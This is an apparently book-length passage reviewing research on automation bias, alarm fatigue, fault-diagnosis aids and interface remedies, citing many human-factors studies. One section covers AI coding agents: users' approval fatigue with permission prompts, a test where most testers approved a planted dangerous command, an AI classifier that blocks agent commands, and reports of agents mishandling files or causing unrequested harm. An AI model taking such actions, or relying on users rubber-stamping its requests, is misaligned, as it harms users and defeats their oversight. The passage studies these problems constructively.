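The best limit depends on how serious a missed fault would be. A designer who will be blamed for missed faults, but not for operators' wasted time, has a strong reason to choose the top row. The resulting false alarms add up across a plant's many detectors, even if those from any one detector may seem harmless. If 1,000 sensors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm in any ten minutes, operators will get about ten false alarms every ten minutes.

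Checking an alarm against a second instrument helps much more than using a slightly better detector, provided the two instruments don't share an error, as the two positions on the *Royal Majesty* did. If two detectors like the one in the first row make independent errors, and both sound an alarm, the chance of a real fault rises from 9% to 91%.

### Ignoring alarms and relying on silence

People respond less often to alarms that are usually false. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students did another task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, answering about a quarter when a quarter were real.

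Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a real alarm from a false one. An operator who answered a random 9% of the alarms in the earlier example would deal with only about nine of the 99 faults that the detector caught. Answering all of them or none would be better, depending on the stakes. If 9% of alarms are real, answering them all is better whenever the harm from a missed fault is more than about 11 times the burden of a response. At a reactor or a refinery, it nearly always is. But an operator can't answer every alarm during an alarm flood, and someone who has answered 50 false alarms in a row may no longer believe that the next one could be real.

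Ignoring a real alarm is disuse rather than an omission error, because the aid did signal the problem. Researchers divide an operator's dependence on a warning system into compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means carrying on with other work while the system is silent.

Compliance and reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms, and the researchers made both errors equally noticeable. People complied more with the aid that tended to miss conflicts and relied more on the one that tended to raise false alarms.

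This behavior is sensible. Moving the limit from the top row of the table above to the bottom raises the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 89%, so operators have more reason to attend to each one. It also raises the number of faults that trigger no alarm from one to 18, so operators have less reason to assume all is well when no alarm sounds. Trust fell by similar amounts with both unreliable aids, so a general loss of trust can't explain why people treated them differently. A designer who measured only trust would not have known whether people were ignoring warnings or checking the drones themselves.

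Outside the laboratory, false alarms are usually easier to notice than missed faults. A false alarm makes a noise and wastes the operator's time, while a missed fault may stay hidden for months or correct itself. Operators therefore learn quickly that a system gives false alarms, but when a system misses faults, they may keep assuming that no alarm means no fault.

### Drug alerts and permission prompts

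Medical students overlooked unsafe drugs when the prescribing software failed to show an alert, and practising clinicians dismiss many of the alerts that do appear. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of these overrides result from a loss of attention that hospital staff call alert fatigue.

A high override rate can reflect sound judgment, because the software may warn about an interaction that the doctor already knows about and is monitoring, or about a drug the patient has taken safely for years. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues judged about half of a sample of overrides in American outpatient care to be appropriate. But a doctor who has rightly dismissed the last 20 alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

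Programmers now have a similar problem with AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on the user's computer. Many of these agents, including Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

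These rates can't show whether users read the requests. If 3% of commands are unwanted, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some things closely. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a routine command does, so they would probably reject more plans even if they read both with equal care.

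Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During each tester's coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers may have been less careful than programmers at work, because nothing they did in the test environment could damage their own projects. Some of the decline may also have come from differences between testers, since those who clicked through requests quickly would have reached their fiftieth sooner. Still, even the early rate is very low for a command meant to look dangerous.

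Interviews and surveys support the idea that repetition makes users less careful. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

A user who chooses "Always Allow" in effect switches off the alarm. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed its coding agent, Codex, to run every command beginning with "python". That permission is far broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had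 approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request lacked information the user needed to judge it, such as which files a command would change.

More careful reading would not have helped much with those 31. A request to run a script called setup.py looks the same whether the script installs a program or erases a folder. The operators at Three Mile Island had the same difficulty with the relief valve's indicator light, which showed whether a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

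### Software that sorts the alarms

If operators can't attend to every alarm, software can choose which ones they see. Suppose 100 alarms sound in ten minutes, one of them matters, and the operator has time to check ten. An operator who picks ten at random will miss the important one 90% of the time. If software ranks it in the top ten 95% of the time, an operator who checks those ten will miss it 5% of the time.

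But the same software could do harm on a quiet day. If only ten alarms sound in an hour, the operator can look at all of them. Software that hides the important one 5% of the time would make the operator miss alarms they would otherwise have seen. It is therefore safer to sort alarms than to hide them, as with other data on a display.

Anthropic's experiment measured both effects for a filter of this kind. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the coding agent's commands, blocks those it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest run without asking the user. The filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It let the other 116 through, including six that the testers had rejected. The filter therefore prevented more than 100 times as many omissions as it created.

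In this experiment, adding the testers' reviews to the filter would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands). This result depends on how poorly the testers reviewed the commands. A programmer who read every command carefully might catch many of the 116 that the filter missed, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

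Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Nevertheless, the difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result.

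Filtering alarms may also remove a reminder that operators still need. The Toledo refinery already had alarm priorities and software that adjusted some alarms to the state of the plant. Its operators could also "shelve" an alarm, which took it off the active list for up to 12 hours. As one tower filled with naphtha on the evening of the fire, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms. The operator already knew about them, and shelving them shortened the list. But the tower was still overfilling, and its liquid was flowing toward the fuel gas drum.

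## Fault-diagnosis aids and the dispute over how much to automate

An operator who notices an alarm still has to find its cause. Software can help by naming a likely fault, and some systems also propose a repair or carry it out. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated spacecraft to study how carefully people check such diagnoses. Their experiments became part of a wider dispute over whether people cope worse with a failure when the machine has been doing more of the work.

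### A plant with hidden readings

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a life-support system that controls the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a space capsule. It normally runs by itself. Now and then a valve sticks, leaks or becomes blocked, or a sensor breaks, and a red alarm light comes on. The operator has to work out which of nine faults has occurred and order the matching repair. A repair takes 60 seconds, and until it is finished the operator has to control the affected part of the system by hand. If the operator ordered the wrong repair, the light stays red. As side tasks, the operator also records the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicks on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

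An aid names the fault when the alarm comes on. The operator can check its diagnosis because each fault produces its own pattern of tank levels and flow rates. Some faults leave the nitrogen flow at its standard level, for example, so a low reading rules them out. But each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds, and the computer logs every click.

The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator would need to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare what people checked with what they should have checked. This partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that nobody can call operators complacent without first saying how much checking is enough. The answer is only partial because the researchers' standard is the checking needed to be certain, and an operator with other work to do might reasonably settle for less.

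### The first wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault unaided. The second had an aid that named the fault, and the third had one that also listed the steps to take. In the fourth group, the aid carried out those steps itself once the student approved the diagnosis. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

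When the aid was right, students who had it ordered the correct repair nearly every time, compared with about 91% of the time for students without it. When it was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who had it (43%) followed its diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

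The aid was still worth having. A correct diagnosis raised the share of correct repairs by about 9 percentage points, and the wrong diagnosis lowered it by about 36. On those figures, the aid increases correct repairs overall only if it is right more than 80% of the time, almost the same threshold as for Skitka's students in the gauge and waypoint tasks.

Other experiments with the same kind of plant produced very different rates. In the 2008 study that began the series, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21% of students followed the wrong diagnosis. In a second study from that year, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 74% did. Manzey and colleagues also ran a second experiment in which some students had already seen the aid make a mistake.

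| Experiment | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Bahner, Hüper and Manzey | 21% |
| Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 43% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, no earlier mistake | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, one earlier mistake | 5% |

Some of this variation may come from skill. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the second experiment, that students had to pass a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding before taking part. People who can easily diagnose a fault themselves should find it easier to check a diagnosis. In the study with the 74% rate, students opened only about 60% of the relevant readings while the aid was working properly. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of them, and those who followed it had opened 49%.

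### Looking without seeing

Skitka had proposed that people follow wrong advice either because they don't look at other information or because they look at it and discount it. According to the click log, seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first 2012 experiment had skipped something they needed to check. The other 11 had opened every reading necessary to see that the aid was wrong.

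Manzey and colleagues suspected that those 11 had opened the readings without taking them in, rather than discounting the evidence. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. This is weak evidence on its own, because the extra time could be a result of noticing the problem. Anyone who notices that a reading doesn't fit will probably stop to think about it.

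In the second experiment, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven of the 88 students had accepted it. Of these, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and that student could not give a clear reason for following it.

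Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there made a similar error, but here the log proves that the students had the correct figure on their screens.

Discounting therefore seems to have been rare in this task. It may be more common where the evidence is less clear, as with a shadow on a mammogram. A student might also have read the low flow correctly, decided to trust the aid, and then remembered the flow as normal. But the researchers asked their questions almost immediately, which makes this less likely, and only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

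This result means that accident investigators can't conclude an operator read a page just because records show the operator opened it. A record that the operator never opened the page is still good evidence of a failure to check.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Half of the students in the second experiment saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final, wrong one. Each of the four groups had 22 students.

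| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake by the aid | 6 | 3 |
| One earlier mistake | 0 | 2 |

Overall, nine of the 44 students who had not experienced the early mistake followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Fisher's exact test gives a p just under 0.05, so the difference is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the early mistake had almost no effect.

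Manzey and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the effect on behaviour lasted. Students who had seen the early mistake went on opening 97% of the necessary readings during the longer session, compared with 92% for the others. Their self-rated trust in the aid fell sharply and then slowly recovered, but they did not check less as it recovered. The counts of three and two are too small to show whether the protection was fading. An operator at work might see thousands of correct diagnoses between mistakes, and a two-hour session can't show how long the lesson would last under those conditions.

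Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experience of one kind of failure protects people against another. They trained 23 students with an aid that raised the alarm and named the fault. For about half of them, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults in training. The researchers told the others only that it could fail. In the test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

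The practice helped students find the first fault that the aid missed. Of those who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. The trained students also checked more while no alarm was on, making about 19 clicks a minute compared with the other group's 14. But the practice had no effect on how carefully students checked a diagnosis, and both groups were about equally likely to follow the wrong one.

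Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had earlier found the reverse. Students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the readings more often when the aid was silent. They seem to have learned about a particular weakness of the aid instead of becoming more careful with it in general.

That may be a sensible way to learn. A program that overlooks a leak could have a quite different defect from one that mistakes a leak for a blockage, so one error is only modest evidence of the other. But learning this way limits what training can do, because instructors can include only the failures they know about, and a brittle aid fails in ways its designers did not foresee.

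### The effect of a first failure

Among the students who had received only a warning, 80% overlooked the first fault the aid missed, and 22% overlooked the second. Researchers call this a first-failure effect, meaning people cope much worse with an aid's first failure after a reliable period than with later ones. The second fault does not seem to have been easier to notice, because 18% of the students with practice overlooked each fault.

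If the effect is general, many experiments understate the danger to operators at work. Skitka's students encountered twelve failures in about an hour, so they made most of their responses after they had good reason to expect another failure. A plant operator may encounter one failure in several years, and it will be their first or close to it.

The evidence is mixed, though. If a period of reliability makes people careless, a longer one should make them more careless. In the second 2012 experiment, 27% of students without earlier experience followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only 14% did so after 20. Chance could easily explain that difference, but it does not support the idea that carelessness grows with each success. The students had also had more practice by the end of the longer session, which may have offset any growth in carelessness.

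The 74% who followed a wrong diagnosis in the 2008 study had already seen the aid miss two faults in the same session, so they had good reason to know it could fail. "First" therefore seems to mean the first failure of a given kind. This makes the effect harder to predict, because people may not group failures the way an experimenter does.

### Whether more automation means a harder fall

In the first 2012 experiment, students with the most automated aid did best while the aid worked. They ordered a correct repair after an average of 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for students with either of the other aids. All three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment, so students with the most automated aid evidently accepted it sooner. For the most complicated faults, a full check included adjusting the controls and watching what happened, and these students tended to skip that step.

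The researchers then took the aids away for the last 40 minutes. Students who had used the two simpler aids kept the oxygen in range better than they had at the start of the day, before they had any aid. Students who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than at the start. They fell behind only in controlling the plant by hand, which the aid had been doing for them, and their ability to diagnose faults had not suffered.

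This pattern fits a general claim about automation that the more the machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall hardest. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), citing a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014.

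Each of the 18 experiments had compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, then by how well people performed with them. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the orders match perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. They treated two versions as tied on performance unless the difference was statistically significant.

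| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The results are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence that more automation helps while it works is much stronger than the evidence that it harms situation awareness or performance after a breakdown. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. With the more usual two-sided test, p is about 0.001 for performance while the automation worked, 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness.

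Tau also measures only order, not size. It would be −1 whether the most automated version delayed people by one second after a breakdown or caused them to lose the plant. To judge whether a gain in daily work justifies a loss in a rare breakdown, a designer needs to know the size of each, which the averages in the table don't show.

The harm appeared greatest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that compared such automation with automation that only analysed information, the average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that people who still have to choose an action understand the situation better. They advised designers who worry about breakdowns to leave operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

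The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory. In one of them, the experiment with the four groups of students, the aid that listed the steps to take did no detectable harm compared with the one that only named the fault, but the aid that carried out the steps did. This suggests that the harm begins when an aid carries out the steps rather than when it chooses them. The icing experiments with status and command displays did not settle the matter either.

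The definition of failure also matters. In the meta-analysis, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the work themselves. The researchers counted following wrong advice separately, as a sign of poor situation awareness. In the four-group experiment, the degree of automation had no clear effect on that error. Six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis with the simplest aid, seven with the middle one and five with the most automated.

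Details of the design may matter as much as the degree of automation. In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues used nearly the same plant with an aid that acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the operator stopped it. People with that aid spent more time checking diagnoses than people with a less automated one. Agreeing quickly could not make the aid act sooner, so checking did not delay it. In Manzey's version, the aid acted as soon as the student approved, and students approved sooner.

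### Crews in a nuclear plant simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments included students, and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) thought the evidence was weak for complex workplaces. They tested the claim with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's entire control room.

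Wickens and colleagues describe the study in their reply. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system, each automating more of the work than the last. During the tests, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than those with less, and scored better on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

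Jamieson and Skraaning had already explained, in an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, why they expected the model to fail in such places. They argued that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from so many interactions that nobody can deduce from experimental data how people will perform in them. They preferred to study such systems directly and draw design principles from what they found. This argument weakens their own conclusion as well as their opponents', because if results from a simulated spacecraft can't predict what happens in a nuclear plant, results from one procedure system in one plant may not predict what happens in another.

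Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment could not have tested the model properly, mainly because the valve had failed while the automated procedure system kept working. A system that helps crews deal with faults might well be more helpful the more it does. A proper test would have required the procedure system itself to stop, suggest a wrong step or fail to report the state of the valve.

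This seems to be their strongest objection, and it limits the study to the narrower conclusion that more automation did not leave crews unable to deal with a fault in the plant. That is still useful, because many engineers worry that operators who leave routine work to a machine will react slowly to anything unusual, whether or not the machine caused it. The crews in this study showed no sign of that.

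The study's size is also a problem. Wickens and colleagues count eight crews in each condition and suggest that this may have been too few. A comparison of eight crews who each try both versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect is large enough to make nearly nine crews in ten do worse with more automation. A smaller but still dangerous effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiments in the meta-analysis were often small as well, but combining studies can reveal a pattern that none of them could establish alone.

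A lack of crews does not explain the result for situation awareness, which favoured more automation. Wickens and colleagues objected to the measure, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, not whether they knew what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is crucial and still be wrong about whether it is open, as the crew at Three Mile Island were. The measure may also partly reflect operators' general knowledge of their plant.

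The study also did not measure how crews performed while everything worked, so it could not show a trade-off between normal operation and failures. This objection matters less, because Jamieson and Skraaning mainly disputed that automation makes crews perform worse when something fails, and researchers can test that without measuring the benefits of automation.

The operators rated themselves as more out of touch with the process in the more automated versions, which supported the other side. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews had performed just as well. Wickens and colleagues thought this dismissed inconvenient data. Such ratings are a poor guide to performance, as the pathologists' confidence in their estimates and the pilots' liking for head-up displays showed. But the study had so few crews that their unchanged performance is not strong evidence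 either.

In another study of nuclear operations, Tao (2021) tested computerised emergency procedures at different degrees of automation. At a high degree, operators performed well and had a lighter mental workload, but their situation awareness declined. These results agree with the meta-analysis but not with the awareness result from the relief-valve study. They don't show how the operators would have coped if the procedures had been wrong.

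Wickens and colleagues acknowledged that their meta-analysis included few real operators in realistic settings, and called it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies there. A better test would put professional crews in a full simulator and have the aid itself fail after a long period of working reliably. This would be expensive because each crew can experience only one first failure.

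Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this question in 2024 with a close study of several airline accidents, and argued that automation failure in real work is more complicated than most experiments allow. Wickens and colleagues distinguish a fault in the plant from a fault in the aid, which is clear for a valve and a procedure system. But in the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver and the autopilot both kept working as designed after the antenna cable came loose, and it is hard to say whether the loose cable was a fault in the plant or in the aid.

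## Designs, training and rules meant to prevent these errors

Practice with an aid that fails protects people mainly against the kind of failure they practised, so designers and regulators have looked for remedies that don't require them to foresee each kind. These remedies change how or when the aid gives advice, what the display shows, or what the person using it has to do. Nearly all of them take extra time, and they can make people more willing to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice.

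### A route for each side of the storm

The pilots who sketched their own routes thought about the forecast because they had to choose a direction at each fork. Smith and colleagues wanted to keep the computer's search but still have pilots choose, so they proposed that the program find the best route of each class, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and show them together. Having to choose between two routes might prompt a pilot to ask which would be safer if the forecast were wrong, whereas seeing a single finished route doesn't.

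The researchers did not test this design, and their San Antonio results give some reason to doubt it. Most of the pilots in the automatic group who took the eastern route had already explored another way around the storms. A9, for instance, would have found the same turbulence on the western route if the program had drawn it for him. A second route would have helped A9 more if the display had also compared how far each route was from the nearest severe storm.

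There may also be too many classes to show. A route can pass each storm on the left or the right, so *n* storms can produce up to 2ⁿ classes, or 1,024 for ten storms. The designers would have to choose a few. Smith and colleagues warned that pilots might fixate on the options shown and miss a better one or fail to notice that one was poor. They advised keeping the sketching tool, because the pilots on the New Orleans flight had disagreed, for good reasons, about which way to go.

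The researchers also suggested that the program alert operators when a proposed route passed too close to a developing storm, or that it not display such routes at all. Either measure would probably have worked on the San Antonio flight. But the designers would first have had to recognise that the forecast was uncertain and choose a minimum distance from storms, and they could then have built that distance into the route search itself. Such an alert protects operators only from weaknesses that the designers already know about.

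### Deciding before the computer does

Automated aids usually suggest a solution for the person to check, but a critiquing program checks the person's work as they go. It compares each step with its own rules and flags any mistake it finds. This is meant to keep the program from shaping the person's first view of the problem.

Philip Smith, one of the flight-planning researchers, helped test the idea in blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could react with a transfusion. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with samples of red cells that carry known antigens, or surface markers. If a sample doesn't react, the patient probably has no antibodies to the antigens on it, and the technologist can rule those antibodies out. But a weak antibody may fail to react, so a technologist who follows the rule mechanically can rule out an antibody the patient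 has.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compared two programs in a pilot study of 32 certified technologists. The study dates from the 1990s, and the journal later put it online. One program completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked, while the other left the analysis to the technologist and critiqued it. Technologists made 29% more errors with the program that did parts of the work. Because everyone had some help from a program, the study shows which role was safer but not whether either was better than working alone. The group made that comparison in a larger project published in 1999, and found that technologists with critiquing made significantly fewer errors than those without it.

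Critiquing can work because the program's objections direct the technologist's effort to the cases that need it. Suppose a technologist answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the program is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 74% of cases, and about 97% of those shared answers will be right. They will disagree in the other 26%, and the program will be right in about two-thirds of those. But if the two tend to make the same mistakes, the program will not object to many of the technologist's wrong answers.

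Critiquing saves little work, because the person still has to produce an answer. It is also less suited to tasks in which the hard part is finding a good option. On the flight to Joliet, a critiquing system could have flagged the headwind on the southern route. But six of the ten pilots in the sketching group found the northern route without help, and suggesting that route to the other four would have been quicker than critiquing their choices.

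In a simpler version, people commit to an answer before they see the aid's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting advice quickly. In the other two, people had to wait for the advice or click to see it. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation.

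Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also tended to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, which is a problem if those who dislike it are the most likely to accept advice unchecked. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in fields such as health care to tolerate more friction than consumers would. That may be true of a radiologist with one difficult scan, but a doctor who has to enter a provisional opinion before each of 60 routine prescriptions will soon start entering them without thinking.

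Newer tests with clinicians are less encouraging than the meal experiment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them stick to it, which reduces commission errors when the AI is wrong but causes new errors when the AI is right.

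In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 clinicians to see an AI's opinion on written cases either before or after giving their own. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using conventional resources averaged 75%. The AI scored 90% by itself, so the clinicians had few wrong opinions to resist. Asking people to decide first is likely to be worthwhile only where the aid makes more mistakes, or where its mistakes are much more harmful than the person's.

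### Confidence for each case

Operators usually know at most how reliable an aid is overall, and they can't tell from that which suggestion to doubt. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) returned to the simulated icing system with thirty instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches. Half were given only the system's overall reliability, and half were given a continually updated display of its confidence.

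Pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. This last result is valuable because a pilot who follows wrong advice may still avoid an accident if they notice within seconds that the aircraft is responding badly.

The stall rates from the earlier icing experiment suggest how much such a display could help. If pilots always followed an aid that was right 70% of the time, they would stall in about 39% of encounters, compared with 30% if they had no aid. An aid with about the same overall accuracy might report high confidence in 60% of encounters and be right in 95% of those, but in only a third of the rest. If pilots followed this aid only when its confidence was high, they would stall in about 25% of encounters, which is fewer than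 with no aid.

The gain depends on the confidence figure being accurate. An aid calculates this figure from the same model and data as its advice, so the figure may be most misleading in situations the designers did not foresee. The flight-planning program could have shown complete confidence that its eastern route was clear of storms, because it treated the forecast as certain.

People also differ in how they respond to such information. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft-identification experiment, participants read on some trials that the source of their advice had been extensively tested, and on others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the well-tested source and 4.6% with the other. Members of the public changed theirs almost equally often, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The researchers take the cadets' behaviour as a sign of good calibration. It would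 be in real life, but the experiment assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the label did not indicate whether the advice was right. The cadets' willingness to believe the label would also make them easier to mislead with a false one.

A language model can express doubt in words. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people answers to medical questions from a simulated AI search tool. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the tool less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases with the same meaning had a weaker effect. Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers on over-reliance on generative AI also lists first-person expressions of uncertainty among the measures that help, along with having the AI critique its own answer and giving explanations designed to help people check it.

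### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations often only make advice more persuasive, though designers long hoped they would help users spot bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, adds that explanations can increase misplaced trust both when they are too simple and when they demand too much thought, especially among people who know little about AI.

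The time that checking takes accounts for much of this. In the earlier example of an aid that is seldom wrong, a check saves only six seconds on average, so a ten-second check isn't worth making. An explanation that takes another ten seconds to read doesn't change that, but one that shortens the check to three seconds makes it worthwhile.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this reasoning in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In an easy maze, people can check the AI's answer about as quickly as they can read an explanation of it. In a hard maze, an explanation that draws the path makes checking much faster. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. The participants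 seem to have weighed whether checking was worth the effort, which is evidence against the view that people defer to machines by reflex.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tests an apparently opposite approach, leaving out part of the explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths, a simplified version of the problem the flight-planning program solved. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. They are meant to make the reader do some of the reasoning, but they may also be quicker to check than full ones.

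Neither approach helps much when the aid leaves out a factor. An explanation of a route can list every leg and every storm in the forecast without showing that the forecast may be wrong. A display can expose that kind of mistake only if it shows something besides the aid's own reasoning.

### Displays that show the process

Several pilots planned the start of their flight from the wrong weather map, even though the screen showed what time the map was for. Smith and colleagues concluded that a display must make its state obvious, and that merely putting such information on the screen isn't enough. Tinting the background of every forecast map would be an easy way to do this. They also advised designers to limit the data they display and to combine items that pilots need together, such as turbulence and precipitation at each altitude.

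Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, shows operators the physical laws and limits that govern a process, so that even a fault nobody anticipated appears as readings that do not fit together. Suppose ten litres a minute flow into a tank and seven flow out. The contents should rise by three litres a minute. If they rise by only one, two litres a minute are unaccounted for. A display that draws the expected and actual rise side by side will reveal this discrepancy, whether it comes from a leak, a stuck valve or a broken sensor, without a separate rule for detecting each. The operator then has to work out the cause.

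Borst and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to automated advice in a simulation of air traffic control. Sixteen people monitored software that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, and had to step in when it was wrong. A diagram showed them which speeds and headings would bring an aircraft into conflict with another. For some of them, the diagram also linked each forbidden area to the aircraft that caused it. In a complex traffic scenario, people with these links were significantly better at detecting and diagnosing faults in the advice.

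The links also seem to have encouraged people to take control from the software whether or not it was at fault. That may be sensible, since people who understand the traffic well enough to see a good solution have less need for the software's. But if the software is meant to let a controller handle more aircraft, a display that leads the controller to do the work again removes part of the benefit. Building such displays also requires a detailed analysis of each process, and sixteen people in one simulation are not enough to show how large the gain would be for working controllers.

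### Instructions, partners and accountability

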